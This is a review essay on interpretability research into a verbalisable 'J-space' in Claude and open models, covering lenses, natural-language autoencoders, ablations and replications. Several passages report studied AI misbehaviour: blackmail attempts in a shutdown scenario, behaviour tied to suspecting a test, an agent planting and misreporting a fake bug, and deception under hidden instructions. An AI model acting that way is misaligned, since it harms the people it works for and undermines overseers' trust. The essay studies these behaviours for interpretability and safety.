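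In the blackmail scenario, the template lens showed the whole word. Its vocabulary is fixed in advance, though, and the researchers had to filter out words that rank high on many unrelated texts. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used 2,400 prompts on five open models to measure how much a fixed vocabulary limits such a lens. A template lens with 38,400 entries placed the intended intermediate in its top ten on about 22% of prompts, mainly because only 26% of the intermediates were in its vocabulary. When the researchers added the missing intermediates, it succeeded on 68 to 81% of prompts.

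Their alternative, Concept Lens, treats high-ranking tokens as possible beginnings of phrases, which the model completes given the original prompt. To get a vector for a candidate such as "black hole", the researchers ask the model to remember it, follow that request with an unrelated sentence about Paris, and average the activations over the sentence. They then rank the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation. The intermediate reached the top ten on 37% of prompts with clues from the J-lens and on 55% with clues from the R-lens.

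Whole phrases can express relations that single words can't. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but Concept Lens showed "youngest person" for the first and "contradiction between the statements" for the second. The model generates these phrases with the prompt in its context, so a plausible phrase is weak evidence by itself. Swapping the vectors is a better test. Across models, it brought the predicted answer into the top ten in 28 to 61% of trials.

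Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens needs no fixed vocabulary or list of first tokens. It pairs a model that proposes phrases, called the oracle, with one that converts them into vectors. The researchers train the converter on template vectors and then freeze it. They reward the oracle when a weighted sum of its phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, comes close to the activation. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle's phrases included "expose his affair and".

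At most positions the oracle's phrases resemble the text that comes next, but at punctuation and line breaks they often comment on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model continued the text from that point, it produced ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". Gong and colleagues estimate that an oracle lens for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on one A100 processor, while a template lens takes 20 to 30 hours plus up to $2,000 in fees.

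### Natural-language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) produce free-text descriptions of activations. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has a verbaliser, which turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. The two are trained together to reproduce the whole original activation. This means an NLA may reveal things that the model itself can't report.

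In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better with natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the model's own activations than with the text itself. Viswanath's NLA also identified nearly all the injected remainders that Llama-3.3-70B couldn't name, with no false positives in four controls.

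The weakness is in the training objective. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it while being wrong about what the activation does. The reconstructor is trained alongside the verbaliser, so it can learn to use false statements as long as they are informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose training on the range of activations compatible with a description, which slows the growth of unsupported claims. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens is less prone to this problem because its reconstructor is frozen.

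An auditing test compared the J-lens with an NLA. An AI investigator received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and had to judge eighteen claims about what the model had represented internally. It could request readouts at any position, and a grader scored each verdict and its evidence out of ten. On four transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the top 25 J-lens words from one layer as with NLA descriptions. Those transcripts covered suspicion of being tested, a planned rhyme, a misreported calculator result, and a model that kept writing an answer it knew was wrong.

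The J-lens did worse on the other two cases. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one, which a displayed reward function favored. The J-lens showed "reward" and "contestant", which were too vague to establish how the model had interpreted the situation, and it scored 4.5 against the NLA's 10.0. In the other, the model answered an English message in Russian, and the J-lens scored 6.0 against the NLA's 9.9. One claim was that the model had assumed the user was a Russian speaker before reaching the word "vodka", but the J-lens showed nothing Russian that early. The answers counted as correct came from earlier NLA results, so the J-lens may have missed something or the NLA may have produced a false claim. The reviewer considers the claims plausible but doesn't trust NLAs enough to be sure of them.

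Mathematics is a harder test because a description has to match a particular calculation. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave about 900 competition problems to three open models, which had to answer immediately. They applied each model's NLA at the last position before the answer. In one of the best cases, Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

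Such cases were rare, and even these could be guesses. An NLA that recovers the rough problem and the likely answer can fill in plausible steps between them, and the descriptions didn't reconstruct activations better than plausible invented steps could. In another problem, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description suggested that it was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, which is 561. Editing the description and steering the model with the difference corrected the answer. But across 65 similar candidates, this method fixed 11 answers, and using the edit from a random other problem fixed 10. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that open NLAs may reveal unwritten reasoning, but not reliably.

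More training doesn't clearly help. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 problems with Qwen3-8B and checked whether descriptions named a plausible solution technique. The score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Details of a calculation may contribute too little to the whole activation for the training to preserve them.

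### Training what a model would say

If models reason with representations of things they could say, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it about the situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The same model was shown principles from Anthropic's constitution and wrote reflections in answer. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections, not on its behaviour in the tasks.

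Without being asked to reflect, the model had to summarise progress in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. On a scale from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were also more prominent in the trained model's J-lens before it began to write. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the ablation didn't make models less honest in general.

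The second test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, and its result was less clear. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 words raised it to 0.23. The same ablation raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase may be unrelated to what the training added. The reviewer admires the technique but considers it weak evidence for the workspace account, because many theories of language models could have suggested the same experiment. The ablation on the first test is more specific evidence because it links most of the gain in honesty to directions for words that the model never had to say.

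## Which tasks fail when verbalisable representations are removed

In the honesty tests, Gurnee and colleagues ablated a preselected list of ethical words. In a broader experiment on Sonnet 4.5, they removed whichever words were most active at each position and measured which abilities the model kept. In global workspace theory, well-practised operations don't need the shared store. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping one's posture as human examples. A model without its J-space should therefore still write fluently but struggle with questions that require it to infer something and then use it.

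### How the ablation works

At every token position, in each layer of a chosen band, the researchers find the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors, remove the activation's component in their span, and continue the forward pass with what is left. For example, with two vectors instead of ten, suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (1, 1, 0), and the activation is (4, 1, 5). The two vectors span the plane of the first two coordinates, so the ablation leaves (0, 0, 5). It also removes the part of any other concept's vector that lies in this plane.

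The ten vectors can differ at each position and layer, so the experiment tests sparse combinations of directions rather than one small subspace. It also leaves some of the J-space in place, because roughly 25 vectors are typically active and it removes only ten. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, nevertheless describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request, also expects an ablation to remove only a fraction of each concept, because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. A task the model can still perform may therefore depend on the parts of the J-space that remain.

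The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation all delete ten vectors per position, but over different ranges of layers. The range matters because a layer outside it may rebuild a deleted concept from the rest of the activation.

Deleting "eight" just before the model says it would make the model fail simply because it had lost its next word. The ablation therefore spares any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens in an unedited run. This protects the next word but not later ones. For example, when Claude plans to end a line of verse with "fight", that word is unlikely to come next at the start of the line, so the ablation can delete it. In longer pieces of writing, the ablation can therefore remove part of what the model was going to say as well as the inferences behind it.

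Heavy ablation lowered Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop prompts from almost perfect to near zero. At most positions in ordinary documents, it disturbed the model's predictions much less. Gurnee and colleagues examined some of the predictions that did change and found that they depended on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still produced a plausible next word, but one that would suit many similar texts rather than the specific text it was given.

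### The fourteen tasks

The researchers then ran the ablated model on fourteen tasks. They took seven from existing benchmarks, built six themselves, and reused their 50 two-hop prompts for the last. They measured each score relative to intact Sonnet 4.5's and included intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison.

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Little or none, even when heavy |
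| Odd-one-out | Find the item that doesn't belong | Little or none, even when heavy |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Little or none, even when heavy |
| Sentiment | Classify the attitude of a text | Little or none, even when heavy |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | Little or none, even when heavy |
| GSM8K with written steps | Solve school mathematics problems using a chain of thought | Much smaller than for direct answers |
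| GSM8K answered directly | Solve the same problems without writing any steps | Much larger than with written steps |
| Two-hop questions | Infer an unstated fact and use it | Near zero when heavy |
| Summarisation | Condense a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Put a text into another language | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogy | Complete an analogy | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
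| Caesar cipher | Decode text in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | Write a poem in a set form | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse a text, classify it and extract parts of it, but can no longer build an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on that picture. This conclusion fits the results on two-hop questions and summaries well.

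The ablated model's poor performance on TriviaQA is harder to explain, because many trivia questions ask for a single fact. The researchers name one-step factual recall as an example of what survives without the J-space, and Anthropic likewise lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve it. The ablated model did well on MMLU, which also tests knowledge but lists the correct answer among the options. The ablation may therefore make it harder for a model to produce a fact than to recognise one.

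### Writing as a substitute for storage

The two versions of GSM8K use the same problems, so the difference in results must come from how the model answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought lets the model write down what it would otherwise have to hold in its J-space.

Suppose a shop receives 4 boxes of 17 pens and sends back 8 pens, and the model is asked how many are left. To answer directly, it has to compute 68 and hold it until a later layer subtracts 8. The ablation can delete "68" in every layer of the band. If the model writes "68" in the text instead, attention can read it from that token, even in layers below the band. The earlier arithmetic swaps in Sonnet 4.5 support this explanation, because swapping computed intermediates changed the answer but swapping the numbers in the first sum did not.

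He and colleagues ran roughly the reverse experiment. They erased models' written steps, and accuracy fell sharply. The two experiments suggest that models rely heavily on written results when they have them and on internal ones when they don't. The experiments used different models and problems, so they can't show how written and internal storage compare in a single model.

The ablation procedure may explain part of the advantage of writing out the steps. Just before the model writes "68", that number is probably among its ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation rule leaves it intact. When the model answers directly, it is never about to write "68", so the number has no such protection. Writing also divides the problem into easier forward passes, which could make the model more robust even if storage made no difference.

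Writing replaces only part of what the J-space does. It preserves a result between steps, but the model still has to choose and carry out each step inside a forward pass. Text also holds less information than activations do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each new token can carry at most about 17 bits, while an activation contains thousands of numbers. One token is enough to record "68", but an impression of a passage's tone and purpose might take many sentences. This may be why producing text doesn't protect summaries and sonnets, where the words are the finished product rather than notes on what the model has inferred.

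A written chain of thought also makes ablations harder to interpret, as an experiment with the blackmail scenario shows. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake" and "scenario", from Sonnet 4.5's workspace layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The removed vectors could have influenced the decision directly, without the model writing the words. Alternatively, as Nanda points out in the external commentary, the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing such words, and the changed text may then have changed the decision. Nanda still expects some direct effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

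### The same information in two kinds of task

The tasks in the battery differ in many ways, such as their length, their format and the knowledge they require. To compare tasks that depend on the same piece of information, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For each passage, they set four kinds of task:

- name the language;
- use the language to answer another question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it;
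- continue the passage;
- say whether the passage changes language partway through.

They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language at the question's tokens. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French. Its answer for a famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, for the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and for the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two barely changed.

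The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks. So the lens, like a probe, can find a concept that the model isn't using for the task.

In the continuation test, the swap affected only the question. The passage was still in Spanish, and the model could attend to it while writing. The result therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the label "Spanish" at the question to write Spanish. The J-space may still have played a part while the model was reading the passage.

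The test for a change of language is weaker evidence. The researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, and the model correctly answered "Yes" both with and without the swap. It would have answered "Yes" both times if it had compared each sentence with the label in its J-space, because the French sentence wouldn't match "Spanish" and the Spanish sentences wouldn't match "French". The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the label.

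A second experiment used information that is not normally in the model's J-space. In text with fixed-width lines, a model must track the number of characters to know when to start a new line. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that length when spelled out. They then mapped the numbers 40–49 in the J-space to 60–69.

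| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Answer in one example | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | No change |
| State the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern was similar across eleven passages. Numbers were most common in the J-lens when the model had to give the first letter. It never wrote a number in those cases, so the numbers can't have been there just because it was about to say them. The model seems to bring the count into its J-space when it has to do something unusual with it.

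The swap adds little for the line break, because the J-lens showed no numbers to swap. The model placed the line break correctly even so, which is more informative. The lens could have missed a number stored in some other form, as it may have with the number words in the France and China experiment. But it did detect the count in the other two tasks, so when someone asks about the count, the model must at least represent it in a different or additional form.

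### Harder tasks or different tasks

Ablation might simply reduce performance more on harder tasks. The battery can't rule this out, because the tasks that survived also have an easier format, in which the model chooses from a few options or finds the answer in a passage. The seven tasks that failed, apart from GSM8K, require the model to produce an answer itself.

A damaged model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it would fail open-ended ones. If damage lowers the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 6%, the model will still choose it over three options with a probability of 1% each. On an open-ended question, some other word may now have a probability above 6%, and the model will then answer incorrectly. The same damage could therefore leave the model's MMLU score unchanged but greatly lower its TriviaQA score.

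Yet difficulty in the ordinary sense predicts the results poorly. MMLU includes professional questions in law and medicine, while a Caesar cipher follows one simple rule. The ablated model also doesn't resemble a generally weaker model, since it fell below Haiku on some tasks but stayed close to its normal score on others. Researchers could separate the effects of format and reasoning by making the two-hop questions multiple choice and removing the answer options from the MMLU questions.

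The language experiment is less open to this objection. Naming the language of a Spanish passage is hardly more difficult than continuing it in good Spanish, but only the answers to the naming task changed. General damage would also produce a variety of errors, whereas the swap produced specifically French answers (Victor Hugo, "Bonjour" and the franc).

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one. To use only questions that the intact model could answer reliably, they kept 63 items on which it gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when it had to name it and at most 15% when it had to avoid it.

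They then ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, such as "France". Ablating it in the late workspace layers (about 75% to 92% of the model's depth) made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. When they ablated it in the early workspace layers (about 38% to 54%), the model could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly said "France" about five times as often when told to avoid it. Inhibiting another concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

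Damage to the model's ability to output "France" would have made avoiding the word easier, so it can't explain the early result. The model seems to need the early representation to identify which answer to rule out. Avoiding the answer may still be somewhat harder than naming it, but the control with another country makes it unlikely that a general disturbance caused most of the errors.

Dehaene and colleagues proposed a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people and animals learn that one stimulus follows another. Learning the connection appears to require awareness when the stimuli are separated by a second or two. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" might always end with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired Claude's predictions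 across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the workspace account, but longer gaps may also be harder for other reasons, so the result doesn't show whether difficulty explains the impairment.

### Choosing a fair control

Gurnee and colleagues compared the medium ablation with deleting random directions over the same layers. This tests whether the model can tolerate losing a few arbitrary directions, but it doesn't control for how much of the activation is removed. In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only 0.25% of an activation's squared length. If the ten most active J-lens vectors contain 5%, deleting them removes twenty times as much. Removing as little as the control does may leave the model unharmed whatever the directions represent.

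Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long note in the external commentary, much as Ostrow and colleagues do, that the J-lens tends to select directions with large effects inside the model. Deleting J-lens vectors could therefore do more damage than deleting random directions, even if the edits were equal in size and the vectors' connection with words made no difference.

Neither problem explains why some tasks survived the heavy ablation almost unharmed. A large edit to influential directions should disturb most tasks somewhat, unless the tasks rely on those directions to very different degrees or their formats hide the damage. The random-direction control therefore shows that the effect isn't due to editing as such, but it doesn't show that the model specifically needs verbalisable content.

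In a related experiment with better controls, the same researchers asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness and deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors in the first third of the workspace layers. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style with much less language about experience. Control edits of the same size, at the same positions and layers, left the style close to normal.

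Some further controls weakened each activation along directions already prominent in it, taken from sparse autoencoder features or from activations on unrelated text. This resembles the J-space ablation more closely than deleting random directions does. The paper describes no controls matched in size for the fourteen tasks, where they would be equally useful.

The style changed in the same way when the models described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The ablation therefore seems to affect descriptions of experience in general, not just how models represent themselves. In a story-writing test, quality fell only slightly, while the language of experience again became less common.

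Stronger ablations did cause general damage. Deleting more vectors, or deleting them in later layers, tended to make the models' responses incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed. This general damage could explain some of the losses in summaries and sonnets under heavy ablation.

### What counts as automatic

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space automatic, and contrast them with tasks that require flexible reasoning. They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in a language model. But if automatic tasks are defined as those that survive ablation of the J-space, the finding that they survive is true by definition.

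The distinction is informative if researchers can apply it before they run the experiment. The paper proposes that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever later process the prompt calls for. In the line-length experiment, the count has a fixed use when the model breaks a line, but an unusual one when the model has to turn the count into a word and give its first letter. The criterion therefore predicts the difference between the two tasks, which the experiment confirmed.

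The distinction between well-practised tasks and flexible reasoning predicts the results on the fourteen-task battery less well. The ablated model translated badly, although models see so much translated text in training that translation might seem as well practised as continuing a passage. It could still do odd-one-out, which might seem to require flexible reasoning because the model has to work out what the other items have in common. One could explain both results afterwards, for example by saying that a quick comparison is enough to find the odd item, but someone sorting the tasks in advance could easily have put these two in the wrong groups.

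In their discussion of limitations, the researchers say they chose the tasks for the targeted experiments because the distinction between automatic and flexible was clear for them, and that they don't know how far it extends. For an arbitrary computation, they write, "we have no way of predicting in advance" whether it will use the J-space. They say a fuller account would need either a criterion for predicting this or a more precise distinction.

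A measure that doesn't depend on ablation could help. For example, researchers could train small models on the same operation different numbers of times and test whether it stops depending on the J-space with more training. This would also matter for safety, because Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic, and the model could then carry it out without any sign in the J-lens.

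## Tests and objections from outside Anthropic

Most of the evidence for the J-space comes from Claude models, whose weights only Anthropic can inspect. Anthropic shared a draft with three groups of outside researchers and published their commentaries alongside the paper. One of these researchers, Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Other groups have since tested the J-lens on open models as small as GPT-2.

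### Repeating the experiments on Qwen

Nanda's team got mixed results. Swapping a word that Qwen was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction, and instructions to keep a concept in mind worked moderately well. The team also rebuilt the six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues had used to compare lenses. The results for multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, both for reading intermediates and for swapping them. Nanda also counts associations as a success despite low scores, because the test accepted only one answer per prompt and related words ranked high. The poetry and arithmetic results, which were some of the most striking in Claude, did not replicate. Nanda thinks an error by the team or Qwen's weaker abilities could be responsible.

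On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Qwen could therefore be using a shortcut instead of taking two separate steps. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the sum of a "French" direction and a "capital city" direction, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could get "French" from "champagne" and "capital city" from the question, then add them. Swapping France for China would turn "French" into "Chinese" and produce "Beijing", although the model never looked up a capital. In Claude, swapping the intermediate took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which this shortcut doesn't predict. Nanda's team didn't find that the intermediate swap took effect earlier in Qwen, possibly because their questions were too easy, so their replication doesn't confirm that Qwen takes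 two steps.

The team also followed up the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" that appear when Qwen reads ambiguous text. Subtracting these tokens' vectors made Qwen less likely to recognise puns, verse and requests for wordplay. For example, the unedited model explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", while the edited model called eggs nutritious. But subtracting the vectors at any single position had no effect, and ablating them did little, so it isn't clear how much Qwen relies on them.

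Wang and Reid repeated a larger set of experiments on the same model:

| Test | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a word the model is about to report | 59–88% | 69% |
| Swap the intermediate in a two-hop question | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swap one concept under several different questions | 40% | 42% |
| Name an implanted concept | Most trials | Never; best rank 173 |

The swaps worked about as well in Qwen as in Claude, even though Qwen answered only 63% of the two-hop questions correctly without any edit. Ablation had a much weaker effect than in Claude. Removing the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed each activation left 64% of Qwen's correct answers intact, compared with 97% after removing the vectors of ten random tokens, so the choice of vectors did matter. Under heavy ablation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed almost all two-hop questions.

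Qwen and Claude also differed on passages whose language is obvious but never named. In Qwen, the language's name reached the J-lens's top five words whenever the question depended on it and never otherwise. In Claude, the name appeared at similar rates whether or not the question depended on it, and only the effect of swapping it differed. Both results suggest that models use the name selectively.

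Wang and Reid also asked each model to think of a member of a named category. The expected concept never stood out in the J-lens. They conclude that the lens can't detect content that isn't currently influencing the next token. This explanation is doubtful, because the lens uses the same averaged matrix for every prompt and should show any concept stored along its usual direction, whether or not the model is using it. Claude's J-lens did show "Spanish" in tasks where swapping it changed nothing.

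The approach also extends to images. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked questions about each country's capital, so the model had to identify the country, then its capital, then the answer. Editing components related to the country could redirect the final answer, even though they had excluded the answer's own tokens from the edit. Editing components related to the capital as well gave them better control.

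### What the logit lens already showed

Before the J-lens existed, researchers had used the logit lens to argue that models resolve multi-hop questions internally and that multilingual models use English as an intermediate step. One objection to the July study is that its readouts mostly repeat these earlier findings.

The objection is largely right for later layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses in Minerva-7B on a question about the Mona Lisa. At 16% of the model's depth, the J-lens showed the names of painters, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onwards, their outputs were almost indistinguishable. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that the J-lens reveals an answer only a layer or two earlier than the logit lens in Gemma 3 4B.

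*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens to GPT-2 small on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. The comparison mostly agrees with the original study, in which the J-lens also predicted Claude's next token worse than the logit lens did through most of the network.

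In GPT-2 small, the J-lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further ahead, by 8 to 9 nats, giving them probabilities thousands of times lower. This second result is harder to explain, because a lens that averages over later positions should have an advantage there. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the experiment tested how well the lens predicts upcoming text, not how well it recovers intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out.

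The two lenses differ more when researchers use them to edit activations. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a few examples of countries and their capitals, then changed the activation at the final country's token in a single layer. Swapping "France" for "Japan" with J-lens vectors should change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". These swaps succeeded for 73% of country pairs, and for 45% of pairs in a similar task about products and the companies that make them. In the same layers, swaps with logit-lens vectors succeeded for 2% and 16% of pairs, and random edits of the same size for at most 1%. The J-lens edits moved the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length, so a small component can have a large effect in Gemma as well as in Claude.

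The logit lens was better than the J-lens at making Gemma say a particular word. Adding the logit-lens vector for a capital at the last token made that capital the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens vector did so only from layer 28 of 34. The two vectors for the same word were almost perpendicular in layer 8 (cosine 0.06) and fairly close in layer 33 (cosine 0.79). Logit-lens vectors therefore act more like instructions to say a word, while J-lens vectors act more like concepts that later layers use. This difference is the strongest reason to think the J-lens adds something new.

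Zahedi and colleagues also found that J-lens swaps almost never worked on antonyms or English-to-French translation, with success rates of 0% and 1%. Pasting in the whole activation from a prompt containing the new word succeeded 80 to 88% of the time, so the activations contained the information but the lens vectors didn't capture it. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower in early J-lens readouts. "Flat", for example, has 24 senses, and its effect on later words depends on which one applies in context. Ostrow and colleagues would predict this, since averaging removes effects that vary between contexts.

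Even a correct readout can mislead about the order of a model's computation. When Gemma had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at the city's token and at the last token, where it appeared just before "Austin". Across many such questions, swapping the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time, but the model didn't use the copy at the last token. The order of words at the last token therefore wasn't the order of the computation. This weakens the evidence from *J-Space*, in which "spiders" appeared before "eight" at the last token in a Gemma model of the same size.

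Some of these failures come from taking a single average, so several groups have tried alternatives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using fitted weights. This could preserve effects that differ between kinds of context. Ostrow and colleagues propose lenses for features whose effects alternate in sign from token to token. If a nudge changes the next four positions by −1, 1, −1 and 1, the ordinary average is zero. Reversing the sign at every other position before averaging gives 1, so the lens can detect the feature. They have demonstrated this on a toy task.

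### How far the J-space resembles the brain's workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel. A small shared workspace selects some information and broadcasts it to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that locates the workspace in networks of neurons with long-range connections.

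In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache find the resemblance strong. They point out that Gurnee and colleagues selected representations only because the model could report them, then found that the model also used them for flexible reasoning. They also see a parallel in how a few words dominate each J-lens readout, because they think human reasoning relies on discrete symbols that a continuous network of neurons imitates.

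Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation about the first draft concerned ignition. About a quarter of a second after a barely noticeable image appears, a person's brain activity either spreads widely and persists or dies away, rather than rising in proportion to the image's strength. They proposed testing for a similar threshold with inputs of graded strength. Anthropic then added analyses, including the experiment with blended countries. Dehaene and Naccache accept these as evidence of limited capacity, but think it's unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

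They also suggested the local-global test, which neuroscientists use with patients who can't respond. After the sounds AAAA, someone who tracks only recent transitions expects another A, but someone who has learned that every sequence is AAAAB expects B. In people, only predicting B appears to require the workspace. The test would suit a language model because ablating the J-space should impair predictions from the whole pattern more than predictions from recent transitions.

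The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as an implementation detail that matters for neuroscience but not for whether a machine can perform the same function.

### A workspace without modules

In another of the commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long ask what the word "workspace" adds to the findings. They think there is strong evidence that some representations in Claude are available for report and flexible reasoning. They aren't yet convinced of the further claim that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model. For example, concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for fiction might be accessible through separate mechanisms and have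 little influence on one another.

Some of the evidence points towards a stream. In the arithmetic problem, earlier contents of the J-space determined later ones, and some attention heads preferentially relayed J-lens vectors. But Gurnee and colleagues scored those heads on averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. They also do not explain how information gets into the J-space.

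To be a global workspace in the theory's full sense, the stream would also have to broadcast to separate modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence for clearly separated modules. Without such modules, it is hard to say what "global" broadcast means, because a transformer contains many small circuits and only some read the J-space. Butlin and colleagues still accept the term, partly because the modular picture may oversimplify even the brain.

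He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, show that a stricter test would have to identify what one module sends another. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. To find the football, the first module could send the holder's name, and the second would look up that person's location in its own memory. Or the first could somehow send the finished answer, and the second would merely pass it on. In both cases the network answers correctly and fails when the researcher cuts the connection, so neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish the two cases.

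Their solution is to transplant a message between two inputs chosen to give three different answers. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the transplant, the second module's answer reveals what it did with the message:

- "Room" means that it ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that it passed on a finished answer.
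- "Hospital" means that it combined Bill's name with its own knowledge of where Bill is.

He and Wu built a language model with 6.9 million parameters in which modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. In four trained versions, transplanting a message produced the combined answer in 97% of cases. The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When the researchers restored the module's original memory queries, the transplant lost its effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

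The coordinate swaps in Claude pass part of this test. A J-lens vector for "China" doesn't come from another prompt, so it doesn't contain a finished answer to a particular question. The same edit made Claude answer with China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked. This looks more like combining than relaying, provided the vector doesn't contain a mixture of those answers, which the timing experiment on two-hop questions makes less likely. But Claude has no known boundary between a sender and a receiver, so a swap can't identify which part of the network did the combining.

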